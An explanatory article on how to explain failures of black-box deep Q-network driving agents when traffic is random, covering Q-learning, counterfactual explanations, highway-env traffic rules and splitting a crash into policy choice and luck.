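# Explaining the failures of black-box deep Q-network agents when the environment is random and other agents act in it

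## What is a deep Q-network agent, and what would explain its failure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated motorway. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to estimate the long-run reward of each action available in a given situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

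Deep Q-network agents can fail, for example by crashing the car they drive. A developer who inspects the network to find out why will see numerical weights that are hard to interpret. The weights also can't fully explain the crash, since another driver may have contributed as much to it as the ego agent (the agent whose failure someone wants explained). Researchers have therefore developed methods that query the agent and rerun the situation it was in, without inspecting its weights.

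### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A state describes the current situation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, so the same action in the same state can end well one time and badly another. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

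The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state and reward. Bista gives the example of a robot that receives only its current camera image. Identical images can occur at different velocities, so the same action can lead to different results, and the image alone is not a Markov state. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. A neighbouring driver's intention to change lanes is usually left out, so the lane change looks random to the agent.

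The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Only the next reward counts for much when $\gamma$ is near 0, but distant rewards count almost as much as near ones when it is close to 1. The designer also chooses the reward, and Bista warns that a poor choice can lead to behaviour that is optimal under the formula but undesirable in the real system.

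### How a DQN learns and acts

The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after action $a$ in state $s$. It has a recursive structure. The return splits into the reward of the current step and, discounted once, the return from the next step onward. If the agent continues optimally from $s'$, the most it can expect there is the largest Q-value available in $s'$. Averaging over what might happen next gives the Bellman equation:

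$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

For a small problem, a table can hold one Q-value for each pair of state and action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network that took screen images from seven Atari games as input. The network has one output per action, so a single pass computes the Q-values of all actions in a state.

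During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest current estimate, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random, since it would otherwise never find out what the neglected actions bring. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Each step goes into a replay memory as a record of state, action, reward and next state. The training program repeatedly draws a random batch of these records, which breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive moments of play, and computes a target for each:

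$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \quad \text{or } y = r \text{ if the episode ended.}$$

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target $y$ and the network's output for the recorded state and action. Because the target depends on the network, it changes as the network learns. The 2015 version slowed these changes by computing the targets with a delayed copy of the network.

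The delayed copy of the network and the replay memory stabilise training in practice, but they do not guarantee correct Q-values, and Bista points out that they lack a general proof of convergence. Q-values also tend to be too high, because the training target takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, and the maximum tends to fall on one that errs upward. The error then spreads to the states that lead there. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this overestimation as systematic in Q-learning, and finds that Double DQN, a common remedy that uses separate networks to select and evaluate the next action, removes only part of it. An explanation that treats a DQN's Q-values as correct therefore carries over their errors.

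### An invented crash

In an invented episode, the ego agent drives with a neighbour alongside and a follower behind. It makes one decision, KEEP (hold its speed) or BRAKE, and the episode ends. The neighbour cuts in with probability 0.2 and the follower is slow to react with probability 0.1, independently of each other and of the ego agent's choice. KEEP leads to a crash only if the neighbour cuts in, and BRAKE only if the follower is slow.

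| Neighbour | Follower | Probability | Result of KEEP | Result of BRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays in lane | quick | 0.72 | no crash | no crash |
| stays in lane | slow | 0.08 | no crash | crash |
| cuts in | quick | 0.18 | crash | no crash |
| cuts in | slow | 0.02 | crash | crash |

A crash costs 10. KEEP earns 1.5 for progress, crash or no crash. With only one step there is no future term in the Bellman equation, and the Q-values are simply expected rewards:

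$$Q(\text{KEEP}) = 1.5 - 0.2 \times 10 = -0.5$$

$$Q(\text{BRAKE}) = -0.1 \times 10 = -1$$

Suppose that training has reached these values exactly. The agent keeps its speed, the neighbour cuts in, and the car crashes.

The agent's choice maximized its expected reward, although it doubled the risk of a crash from 0.1 to 0.2. The added risk lowers the expected reward by 1, but the progress raises it by 1.5. BRAKE would be the better choice only if the penalty for a crash were more than 15. Someone who finds the choice reckless is objecting to the reward, since the learning worked as it should.

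The same crash could also result from a flaw in how the agent was trained. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, to put games with different scores on one scale, and noted that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones. If the penalty for a crash is 20 instead of 10, the true values become −2.5 for KEEP and −2 for BRAKE, so the agent should brake. But with rewards clipped this way, KEEP brings +1 four times in five and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.6, while BRAKE averages −0.1, so the agent keeps its speed.

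The Huber loss, which Bista describes as the usual choice in modern implementations, has a similar effect here. It penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, so rare disasters affect the estimate less. With its threshold at 1, the best-fitting outputs in the invented episode are 1.25 for KEEP and about −0.11 for BRAKE, whether the penalty for the crash is 10 or 20. An observer who sees only the car and the collision cannot tell whether the agent chose soundly under a questionable reward or relied on a faulty estimate under a reasonable one.

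### What an explainer can see

An explainer has black-box access when it can query the agent's outputs but does not use the internal weights. If it can see only actions, it submits the state before the crash and gets back KEEP. If it can see Q-values, it gets −0.5 for KEEP and −1 for the other action, which also shows the size of the difference between them.

Some methods build on that second kind of access. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe one of them, HIGHLIGHTS, in their survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. It ranks states by the gap between their highest and lowest Q-values and shows the user those where a wrong action would lose the most reward. In this example, the gap is 0.5. Gajcin and Dusparic caution that Q-values are the agent's own approximations and are hard to compare between agents. Q-values are also averages, so a value of −0.5 could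 mean either a certain small loss or a one-in-five chance of a crash, and nobody can read that probability off the network.

To recover it, the explainer needs a simulator that it can reset to an earlier state. This is access to the environment, and it can come with either kind of access to the agent. The explainer returns to the moment before the decision, forces BRAKE, and records what follows. Over many runs, it would find crash rates near 0.2 for KEEP and 0.1 for BRAKE. ACTER, a method that searches for past actions that would have avoided a failure, relies on this kind of access. Resetting the cars' positions does not ensure that the other drivers behave as they did before, so to reproduce their behavior the explainer must also record or control the simulator's random processes.

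Black-box access limits which explanation methods can be used. According to the survey, a method by Olson and colleagues searches the network's internal representation for a state that would have changed the action, while GANterfactual-RL looks for similar states without access to the network's internals.

### What counts as a failure

A search program needs a definition of failure, even when the failure seems obvious, as with a crash. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses a failure function $F$, fixed in advance, where $F(s) = 1$ if the state $s$ counts as a failure and $F(s) = 0$ otherwise.

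A developer or a user may supply the failure function, the rule for what counts as a failure. For example, an energy-conscious passenger may count wasting fuel as a failure as well as crashing, while another passenger may object to a car that drives too fast. The failure function is separate from the reward used to train the agent, and the two can conflict.

The choice of failure rule $F$ changes the explanation. If $F$ marks only collisions, BRAKE is a candidate for what the ego agent should have done. Suppose that braking wastes fuel, because the car must regain its speed, and that a user counts this as a failure too. Then BRAKE fails every time and KEEP fails one time in five, so the advice to brake is worthless to that user. Since $F$ depends only on the state, it can register wasted fuel only if the state includes a record of fuel use.

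### Three requests that sound alike

"Why did it fail?" can be a request for any of three things.

One explanation gives the reason for the action, such as why the agent kept its speed instead of braking. The reason is in the agent's estimates, which some methods break down further. Juozapaitis and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, train an agent with a separate Q-value for each component of the reward. In the invented episode, KEEP scores 1.5 higher than BRAKE on progress and 1 lower on safety. This fully explains the choice, but the explanation would be the same if the neighbour had stayed in lane and nothing had happened.

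Explaining why the car crashed is different, since the answer has to include the neighbour. It crashed because it held its speed and the neighbour cut in. If the neighbour had not cut in, the car would not have crashed, even with KEEP.

A person may also want to know how the crash could have been prevented. The answer has to be an alternative that the ego agent could have carried out. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a car that would have escaped a crash had it been in the left lane, but could not have moved there because another vehicle occupied it. Saying that the car would have been safe in the left lane is true but not useful. In the invented episode, BRAKE was available, but it would have worked only if the follower reacted quickly, and the observed crash doesn't show how the follower would have reacted.

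An explanation can easily shift from an agent's choice to its consequences within a sentence. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin imagines a car that fails to slow down and causes an accident. An explanation could identify that, had the agent preferred safety over speed, it would have slowed down and avoided the collision. One can check whether the agent would have slowed down by changing its preferences, but the claim that this would have avoided the collision depends on what happens on the road and needs separate support.

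### Counterfactual and prefactual

Gajcin's sentence is a counterfactual explanation. By the usual definition, which the survey quotes from Wachter and colleagues, such an explanation says that a result occurred because certain variables had certain values, and that a different result would have occurred if those values had been different and all other variables had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues studied models that make a single prediction, such as whether to grant a loan, where the variables are the entries on the application. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that reinforcement learning needs a wider definition, in which the variable may be a goal, a preference or an outside event, and the result may be a whole plan. For a failure, the natural variable is an earlier action of the ego agent, and the result is the value of the failure function.

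Holding everything else constant is harmless when explaining a decision on a loan form, but in traffic "everything else" includes the vehicle behind, which never had to respond to braking because the agent didn't brake.

A prefactual statement concerns what someone could still do. In the survey's loan example, "Had you had a higher income, your loan would have been approved" is counterfactual, and "if you obtain a higher income, your next application will be approved" is prefactual. The two are interchangeable for a model that makes one prediction, according to the survey, but they call for different methods for an agent that acts over time, because a counterfactual can locate a past mistake and a prefactual can guide the agent out of a bad state. The counterfactual can also be true when the prefactual is false. If the bank raises its threshold in the meantime, an income that would have been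 enough for the first application may be too low for the next.

In the invented episode, the claim "had the agent braked, it would not have crashed" is about one follower on one occasion. Even if that follower was slow, it is still true that braking next time will give the agent a crash risk of 0.1 instead of 0.2, because this claim is about probabilities.

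## How do other agents make the environment unpredictable?

In the invented episode, the follower is slow to react with probability 0.1. A human driver who reacts late is usually tired or distracted, but a Markov decision process does not represent these reasons. It has only one agent, so everything else that moves on the road is part of the environment, which it describes only by transition probabilities.

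### How decisions turn into probabilities

Suppose that the ego agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the neighbour takes action $b$. With several other drivers, $b$ stands for the list of all their actions. Write $\mu(b \mid s)$ for the probability that the others choose $b$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ for the chance of reaching $s'$ once everyone has acted. The transition probability that the ego agent faces is then a weighted average over the others' actions:

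$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

In the invented episode, if the agent chooses KEEP, it always crashes when the neighbour cuts in (probability 0.2) and never crashes when the neighbour stays in lane (probability 0.8). The probability of a crash after KEEP is therefore $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$.

A DQN doesn't compute this sum, but its training has the same effect. The records in its replay memory don't include $b$, so training on many of them averages the cases where a neighbour cut in and the cases where it stayed in lane into a single Q-value.

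Summing over the neighbour's action $b$ doesn't harm learning, because the ego agent can't choose $b$ anyway, but it makes failures harder to explain, because $b$ can't be recovered from the sum. A crash probability of 0.2 could come from a neighbour who cuts in one time in five and always causes a crash, or from one who always cuts in and causes a crash one time in five. The Q-values and the ego agent's choice are the same in both cases, so an explainer who works from them may mistake the neighbour's decision for noise. An explainer with a simulator can record $b$ in every run, and will need that record to work out how much of a failure is due to the policy and how much to chance.

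The formula also assumes that the other drivers choose their actions without knowing $a$. If they can respond before the step ends, $\mu(b \mid s)$ becomes $\mu(b \mid s,a)$, and changing the ego agent's action also changes what they do. The formula further assumes that $\mu$ stays the same over time, which fails if the other drivers are learning too.

A model that assesses loan applications does not act alongside other agents. Gajcin (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, lists random conditions among the main reasons why definitions of counterfactuals from single-prediction models such as this do not carry over to reinforcement learning.

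### Kinds of randomness

Randomness can come from several sources, and other drivers can contribute to most of them. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark that adds controlled disturbances to four Atari games, distinguishes five types of randomness.

With unreliable actions, the agent selects $a$ but the environment carries out $\tilde a$, with probability $C(\tilde a \mid a)$:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} C(\tilde a \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)$$

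The usual Atari version is the "sticky action", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of the one the agent just chose. This sum has the same form as the one for other drivers, but here the noise affects which of the ego agent's own actions is carried out.

Random events come from outside. Some variable $\xi$ takes a value from a fixed distribution $F$, whatever the agent does, and the next state depends on it:

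$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \int P(s' \mid s,a,\xi)\, dF(\xi)$$

In the benchmark's version of Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, the ball has a 0.15 probability of bouncing off a brick without destroying it.

When the dynamics change, the transition probabilities depend on time and are written $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$. The change may be sudden or gradual, or earlier conditions may return.

The remaining types concern what the agent can observe. Sometimes the information is present but hard to extract, as when a network has to work out a ball's position from pixels. In other cases a state variable is missing, such as the velocity of a robot that receives only its current camera image. Even a very large network can't recover that variable without earlier observations.

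The taxonomy has no category for other agents. Where a driver belongs depends on how that driver decides.

| Other driver | Example | Closest type in *STORI* |
|---|---|---|
| random and independent | cuts in one time in five, whatever the ego agent does | random event |
| reactive | brakes when the car in front brakes | none, if the rule is fixed and its inputs are visible |
| with a hidden intention | plans to leave at the next exit | missing state variable |
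| still learning | cuts in more often after it has worked | changing dynamics |

Drivers can react to the ego agent without making the environment random. If a driver follows a fixed rule and the state $s$ includes everything the rule uses, then $s$ and the ego agent's action $a$ determine the next state, however strongly the driver responds. If the driver's response varies, it can be written as $b = g(s,a,\xi)$, where the noise $\xi$ is independent of the ego agent but the response $b$ is not.

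Learning drivers fit their row only roughly, because Barsainyan and colleagues define changing dynamics as a process that runs independently of the agent's actions, whereas a learning driver adapts to what the ego agent does. They also make the replay memory out of date. If neighbours used to cut in with probability 0.1 and now do so with probability 0.3, a memory with equal numbers of old and new records gives an average of 0.2. The network then estimates the value of KEEP at −0.5, so the agent chooses it over BRAKE at −1, although the current value of KEEP is $1.5 - 0.3 \times 10 = -1.5$.

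In *STORI*, Barsainyan and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and STORM rather than a DQN. Both systems learn a predictive model of the environment and use it to improve their behaviour. Each trained for 100,000 steps per environment, with three random seeds. In Breakout, random events reduced performance to 15 percent of its level in the ordinary game. The learned models also predicted far too little variation. The gap between actual and predicted variance grew from 1.25 to about 300 for DreamerV3, and from 1.32 to about 325 for STORM.

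Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that an explainer without a simulator could approximate the environment with a model built from simulations or past data. If that model underestimates the variation as badly as the two above did, a proposed alternative will look more dependable than it is.

### A neighbour of unknown type

The neighbour's 0.2 chance of cutting in may be an average over different types of neighbour. Suppose that a quarter of neighbours are aggressive and cut in with probability 0.8, while the rest are calm and never cut in. The overall rate is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$, as before. An agent that cannot see a neighbour's type learns the same values as before and keeps its speed.

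| What the agent knows about the neighbour | Chance of a cut-in | Value of KEEP | Value of BRAKE | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 0.8 | −6.5 | −1 | BRAKE |
| calm | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | KEEP |
| type unknown | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1 | KEEP |

If the agent could see a neighbour's type, it would brake for aggressive neighbours and keep its speed beside calm ones. Its expected reward would rise from −0.5 to $0.25 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times 1.5 = 0.875$. Its crash rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.025, because it would crash only when it braked for an aggressive neighbour and the follower was slow.

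If KEEP ends in a crash, we know the neighbour's type, because calm neighbours never cut in. Braking would have been better against that neighbour, but the agent had no way to know that. The crash comes from missing information. More training won't prevent such crashes, because the learned values are already correct averages for the state that the designer chose. Changing the reward would only move the agent between braking for everyone and braking for no one.

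Barsainyan and colleagues give a formula that measures how much of the variation comes from missing information. For an outcome $X$, an observation $o$ and the true states $s$ that could lie behind it,

$$\operatorname{Var}[X \mid o,a] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}[X \mid s,a]\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big[\mathbb{E}[X \mid s,a]\big]$$

The first term is the randomness that remains even when the true state is known, and the second arises because the agent cannot tell some states apart. Let $X$ be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. After KEEP, the total variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ beside an aggressive neighbour and zero beside a calm one, so the first term is $0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.04$. The other 0.12, three quarters of the total, comes from the difference between the types and would disappear if the agent could see which type of driver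 was beside it.

Past behaviour can supply part of the missing information. The agent should brake once the chance of a cut-in exceeds 0.25, because at that point KEEP and BRAKE are both worth −1. Suppose that 60 percent of aggressive neighbours have changed lanes in the last ten seconds, but only 10 percent of calm ones. By Bayes' rule, a neighbour who has just changed lanes is aggressive with probability

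$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.6}{0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If a neighbouring driver has changed lanes in the last ten seconds, the chance of a cut-in is about 0.53, and the agent should brake. Otherwise the chance is about 0.10, and the agent should keep its speed. Adding this one fact to the state would be enough to change the decision.

A hidden type also affects what an explainer measures. If the explainer copies the whole simulator just before the crash, the copy contains the same aggressive neighbour, and KEEP crashes in about 80 percent of reruns. If it rebuilds the scene from the agent's observation, it has to draw the neighbour's type again, and KEEP crashes in about 20 percent. The agent could have known only about the lower risk, although its actual risk was about 80 percent.

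### What an average leaves out

KEEP earns 1.5 in four out of five runs of the episode and −8.5 in the other. The DQN outputs the average, −0.5, which no single run earns.

Distributional Q-learning keeps the spread. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent should learn the distribution of its random return and not only the mean. If $Z(s,a)$ is the return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, it satisfies

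$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. The mean of $Z(s,a)$ is the ordinary Q-value. A widely used version, QR-DQN, replaces the DQN's single estimate per action with an estimate of the distribution, which it fits by quantile regression. With five equally weighted quantiles, its output for KEEP would ideally be −8.5 once and 1.5 four times. An explainer with access to these outputs could read off the one-in-five chance of disaster without running a simulation.

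The extra information does not necessarily make the agent more careful. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) explains that QR-DQN keeps the standard objective, so it still takes the action with the highest average return. It would therefore choose KEEP. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes its practical advantage to the richer training signal that the network gets from a distribution than from a single number.

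A distribution also does not show where the spread comes from. The five quantiles are the same whether every neighbour cuts in with probability 0.2 or a hidden quarter of them cut in with probability 0.8.

### How the traffic works in highway-env

ACTER's driving experiments use highway-env, an open-source simulator of a multi-lane road. Gajcin and Dusparic write that the simulator's randomness comes from other vehicles, "which operate independently of the agent". Readers can check this in the simulator's code and documentation.

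By default the road has four lanes and 50 other cars, according to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*; the foundation hosts the simulator's documentation. Every car follows two rules, which the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* sets out. The Intelligent Driver Model determines the acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = A\,(1 - r^{\delta} - g^2)$$

Here $r = v/v_0$ is the car's speed $v$ as a share of its target speed $v_0$, and $g = d^*/d$ is the distance it wants to the car in front, divided by the actual distance $d$. If $\Delta v$ is the speed at which it is closing in on that car, the desired distance is

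$$d^* = d_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{AB}}\right)$$ It grows with speed, and grows further when the car is closing in. The default values are $A = 3$ and $B = 5$ m/s² for comfortable acceleration and braking, a minimum distance $d_0$ of 10 metres and a time gap $T$ of 1.5 seconds.

The second rule, MOBIL, governs lane changes. A driver changes lanes if doing so increases their acceleration by at least 0.2 m/s² and does not force the car behind them in the new lane to brake harder than 2 m/s². The rule can also count other drivers' gains and losses in acceleration, but it gives them zero weight by default.

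Both rules use a function that finds the nearest car ahead and behind. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road*, this function searches a list of every vehicle on the road, and the foundation's code for the highway task puts the ego car on that list. The other drivers therefore respond to the ego car as they would to any other car.

The formula determines how hard a follower brakes. For example, a follower may be driving at its target speed of 25 m/s, 50 metres behind the ego car. If the ego car also drives at 25 m/s, the desired distance is 47.5 metres and the follower brakes at about 2.7 m/s². If the ego car has slowed to 20 m/s, the desired distance rises to about 64 metres and the braking to about 4.9 m/s².

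Neighbouring cars' lane changes also depend on what the ego car does, which could invalidate an explanation. If a neighbour and the ego car are both holding 25 m/s, the limit on forced braking permits the neighbour to move in front of the ego car only when it is at least 58 metres ahead, but 33 metres is enough if the ego car has slowed to 20 m/s and holds that speed. Slowing down can therefore let a neighbour cut in, so a claim that the ego car "should have braked" has to allow for cut-ins that did not happen in the original episode.

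The other cars have their own controllers, and the ego agent does not command them. In that sense, ACTER is right that they behave independently of the ego agent. But in the standard simulator their behavior depends on the ego agent, and the paper's description of the highway task mentions no change to the traffic rules.

The simulator makes its random draws at the start of an episode, when it gives each car a random lane and speed and picks its exponent $\delta$ between 3.5 and 4.5. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* contains no random draw in the rules that the cars apply while they drive. The exponent is the only random difference in driving style, and its effect is slight. A car at 20 m/s with a target speed of 25 m/s and an open road accelerates at 1.6 m/s² with the lowest value and 1.9 m/s² with the highest.

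After that, the traffic looks random mainly because the agent sees little of it. By default, the Farama Foundation's observation code gives the agent the position and velocity of its own car and at most four others. The agent doesn't receive the other drivers' target speeds, exponents or intended lanes, or the timer that makes each driver consider a lane change once per second. It also receives nothing about cars more than 10 metres behind, so the slow follower in the invented episode could be invisible to it. In *STORI*'s terms, most of this is missing state rather than random events.

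The simulator could also reproduce the hidden-type example. Its code defines aggressive and defensive classes of driver, and a defensive driver responds four times as strongly as an aggressive one to being too close to the car in front. The default observation does not include a driver's class.

These details affect what an explainer can hold fixed. ACTER's stochastic configuration is meant to cover processes outside the agent's control, such as, in Gajcin and Dusparic's example, the specific behaviour of all other cars. In highway-env, that behaviour depends partly on what the ego agent does. An explainer who changes the ego agent's actions can keep the starting positions, speeds and exponents the same and let the other cars respond. Forcing the other cars along their recorded paths (log replay) produces a different alternative scenario.

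The ego agent decides once per second, but the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract* updates the other drivers 15 times per second by default. They therefore start responding to the ego agent's braking within the same decision step, which is the case where $\mu$ depends on $a$. The same code lets an explainer copy the whole simulation mid-episode. The driving rules draw no new random numbers, so repeated runs of one action sequence from that copy should all end the same way. To resample the conditions, the explainer has to redraw either the exponents alone or the exponents along with the other cars' positions and speeds, and the measured crash rate will depend on that choice.

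## Did the policy cause the failure, or did chance?

In the invented episode, KEEP had a Q-value of −0.5, but the return was −8.5. The shortfall of 8 must come from the agent's choice, the traffic's behavior, or both. An exact formula divides the shortfall between the two, but the split depends on which policy is used for comparison.

### Splitting a return into choice and luck

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average return from state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of an action compares it with what $\pi$ achieves on average:

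$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The luck term compares what happened next with what happens on average after that action:

$$B^\pi = r + \gamma V^\pi(s') - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Added together, they give $r + \gamma V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)$. Over a whole episode, with discounting, the value of each later state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the value of the first state remains:

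$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \left(A^\pi_t + B^\pi_t\right)$$

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derived this result by treating the environment as a second player, "nature", that picks the next state. The luck term is nature's advantage. It averages to zero over the outcomes that can follow an action, just as the agent's advantage averages to zero over the actions that $\pi$ takes. In the 2024 version, luck acts only through the next state. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to random rewards, which the invented episode needs, and to agents that see only part of the state, for which the history of observations, actions and rewards replaces $s$.

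Both papers use the formula to speed up learning, and neither tests it as an explanation of failures. But their experiments suggest that the luck term captures real randomness. In the 2024 experiments on small versions of Atari games, including the luck term made no difference in the deterministic games and improved performance in the random ones. On 47 Atari games, the 2026 agent, a modified DQN with separate outputs for advantage, luck and value, performed about as well as Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, while using a tenth of the data.

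### The verdict depends on the reference policy

If the reference $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, it always chooses KEEP in this state, so $V = Q(\text{KEEP}) = -0.5$ and the advantage of KEEP is zero. The luck term is $-8.5 - (-0.5) = -8$, so the entire shortfall counts as bad luck.

If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its own actions always have an advantage of zero, however badly it drives. This is because its value in a state is defined as the value of the action it takes there. An explainer therefore has to compare a trained DQN with some other policy to find fault with it.

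BRAKE is the obvious alternative. The table also shows the same crash with a different score, which is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so a positive number means added risk.

| Score | Reference | Reference average | Due to choosing KEEP | Due to luck | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward | KEEP | −0.5 | 0 | −8 | −8.5 |
| reward | BRAKE | −1 | +0.5 | −8 | −8.5 |
| crashes | KEEP | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
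| crashes | BRAKE | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Compared with BRAKE, the agent chose well if we measure by reward but badly if we measure by crashes, because braking would have halved the risk of a crash. It had bad luck by either measure. All four rows are correct, and which one to report depends on whether the person asking accepts the designer's reward and on what they think a competent driver would have done.

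The luck column is the same in every reward row only because the episode has a single step. In a longer episode, the luck term contains $V^\pi(s')$, so it also changes with the reference. For example, sliding onto ice counts as worse luck for a policy that can't handle ice.

What counts as luck also depends on what the state includes. Suppose again that a quarter of neighbours are aggressive and that the agent can't tell which. Meeting an aggressive one lowers the value of KEEP from −0.5 to −6.5, which counts as −6 of bad luck, and the cut-in adds another −2. An assessor who knows the neighbour's type, and whose reference policy brakes for aggressive drivers, starts from −1 instead and attributes −5.5 to the choice of KEEP and only −2 to luck. That −5.5 is a fair criticism of the designer's decision to leave the neighbour's type out of the state, but not of the policy.

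### Why crash records exaggerate bad luck

Over 1,000 episodes with KEEP, about 200 end in a crash with a luck term of −8, and about 800 end safely with one of +2. The luck term averages zero, as it should. A developer who reads only the crash reports sees a luck term of −8 and a neighbour who cut in every time, although only one neighbour in five cuts in.

Measuring a policy's ordinary risk of crashing requires the episodes that went well as well as the crashes. Luck accounts for 1 minus that risk on the crash score, so its share is 0.8 for an agent that crashes one time in five and 0.1 for one that crashes nine times in ten.

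Rerunning only crashed episodes also biases the results. When driver types are hidden, copies of these episodes always contain an aggressive neighbour, so the estimated crash rate for KEEP is four times its true value. Starting the reruns from a sample of all episodes avoids this error. Successful episodes also help check proposed causes, since a supposed mistake that is just as common in them explains little about the crashes.

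### Measuring risk by restarting the episode

The end of an episode may not show where it went wrong. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test problem, SkillLuck, in which the correct credit assignment is known. The agent takes 100 actions. Its first action selects either a branch where the last action determines the reward or one where a coin toss determines it, regardless of the agent's later actions. On the coin-toss branch, the last action should get no credit. The paper's method gives it none, but HCA, an earlier method, fails the test because both branches end with the same observation.

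An explainer with a simulator can look at the intermediate states instead. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines the risk of a state, $\rho^\pi(s)$, as the probability that policy $\pi$, starting from $s$, ends in an error state. The explainer can estimate this risk by rerunning the simulator from $s$ many times with new random draws and computing the share of runs that fail. This requires the agent's actions but not its Q-values.

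To divide a rise in risk between choice and chance, the explainer needs three estimates for each step:

- the risk if the reference policy chooses the action;
- the risk if the agent's actual action comes first and the reference policy takes over afterwards;
- the risk from the state that actually came next.

With BRAKE as the reference in the invented episode, the three estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so the agent's choice added 0.1 and the cut-in added 0.8. If the agent's own policy is the reference, the first two estimates are equal, and any rise in risk during the episode is due to chance.

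The estimates need many runs. With $K$ restarts, the standard error of an estimated risk $\rho$ is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)/K}$. For 100 restarts, this is 0.04 at a risk of 0.2 and 0.03 at a risk of 0.1. The difference between KEEP and BRAKE is then only twice its standard error, and an explainer who repeats the comparison at every step of a long episode will find some differences of that size by chance.

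The simulator must also leave something to chance when it reruns an episode. In highway-env, a trained DQN restarted from an exact copy of any state in a crashed episode crashes every time, so the estimated risk is 1 at every step. The estimated risk can rise over the episode only if the explainer randomly resamples what the agent could not see, such as the other drivers' target speeds.

### Failures that no action could have avoided

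A crash is unavoidable only if every available course of action ends in failure. A risk of 1 under the agent's own policy does not establish this, because a better policy might have avoided the crash.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies this idea to patient care. A dead end is a state from which the agent will fail whatever it does, though perhaps only after many more steps. The method learns two value functions. One reaches −1 where a bad ending is certain even with the best choices, and the other falls to 0 where no rescue is possible. The method flags states whose values cross set thresholds, and less strict thresholds flag them earlier, while there is still time to act. In the paper's small grid example, with value functions a little over 90 percent trained, the flags match the true dead ends apart from a few errors. The states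 next to a dead end may matter most, because they can offer the last chance to avoid failure.

Braking leaves a risk of only 0.1, so the decision in the invented episode is not a dead end. But one in ten of the crashes after KEEP would have happened even with BRAKE, because the follower was also slow to react. To identify these crashes, the explainer has to read the follower's reaction from the simulator or rerun the same traffic with BRAKE.

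Checking every alternative is easy with two actions and one decision, but five actions and ten decisions give nearly ten million sequences. A search that covers a small part of them can prove that a failure was avoidable by finding a sequence that avoids it. If the search finds none, the failure may still have been avoidable.

### The same measurements on language-model agents

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed runs of a language-model agent that repairs software. The prefix value of a step is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with its remaining steps. In each failed run, this value starts at the agent's success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the drops along the way add up to the whole loss.

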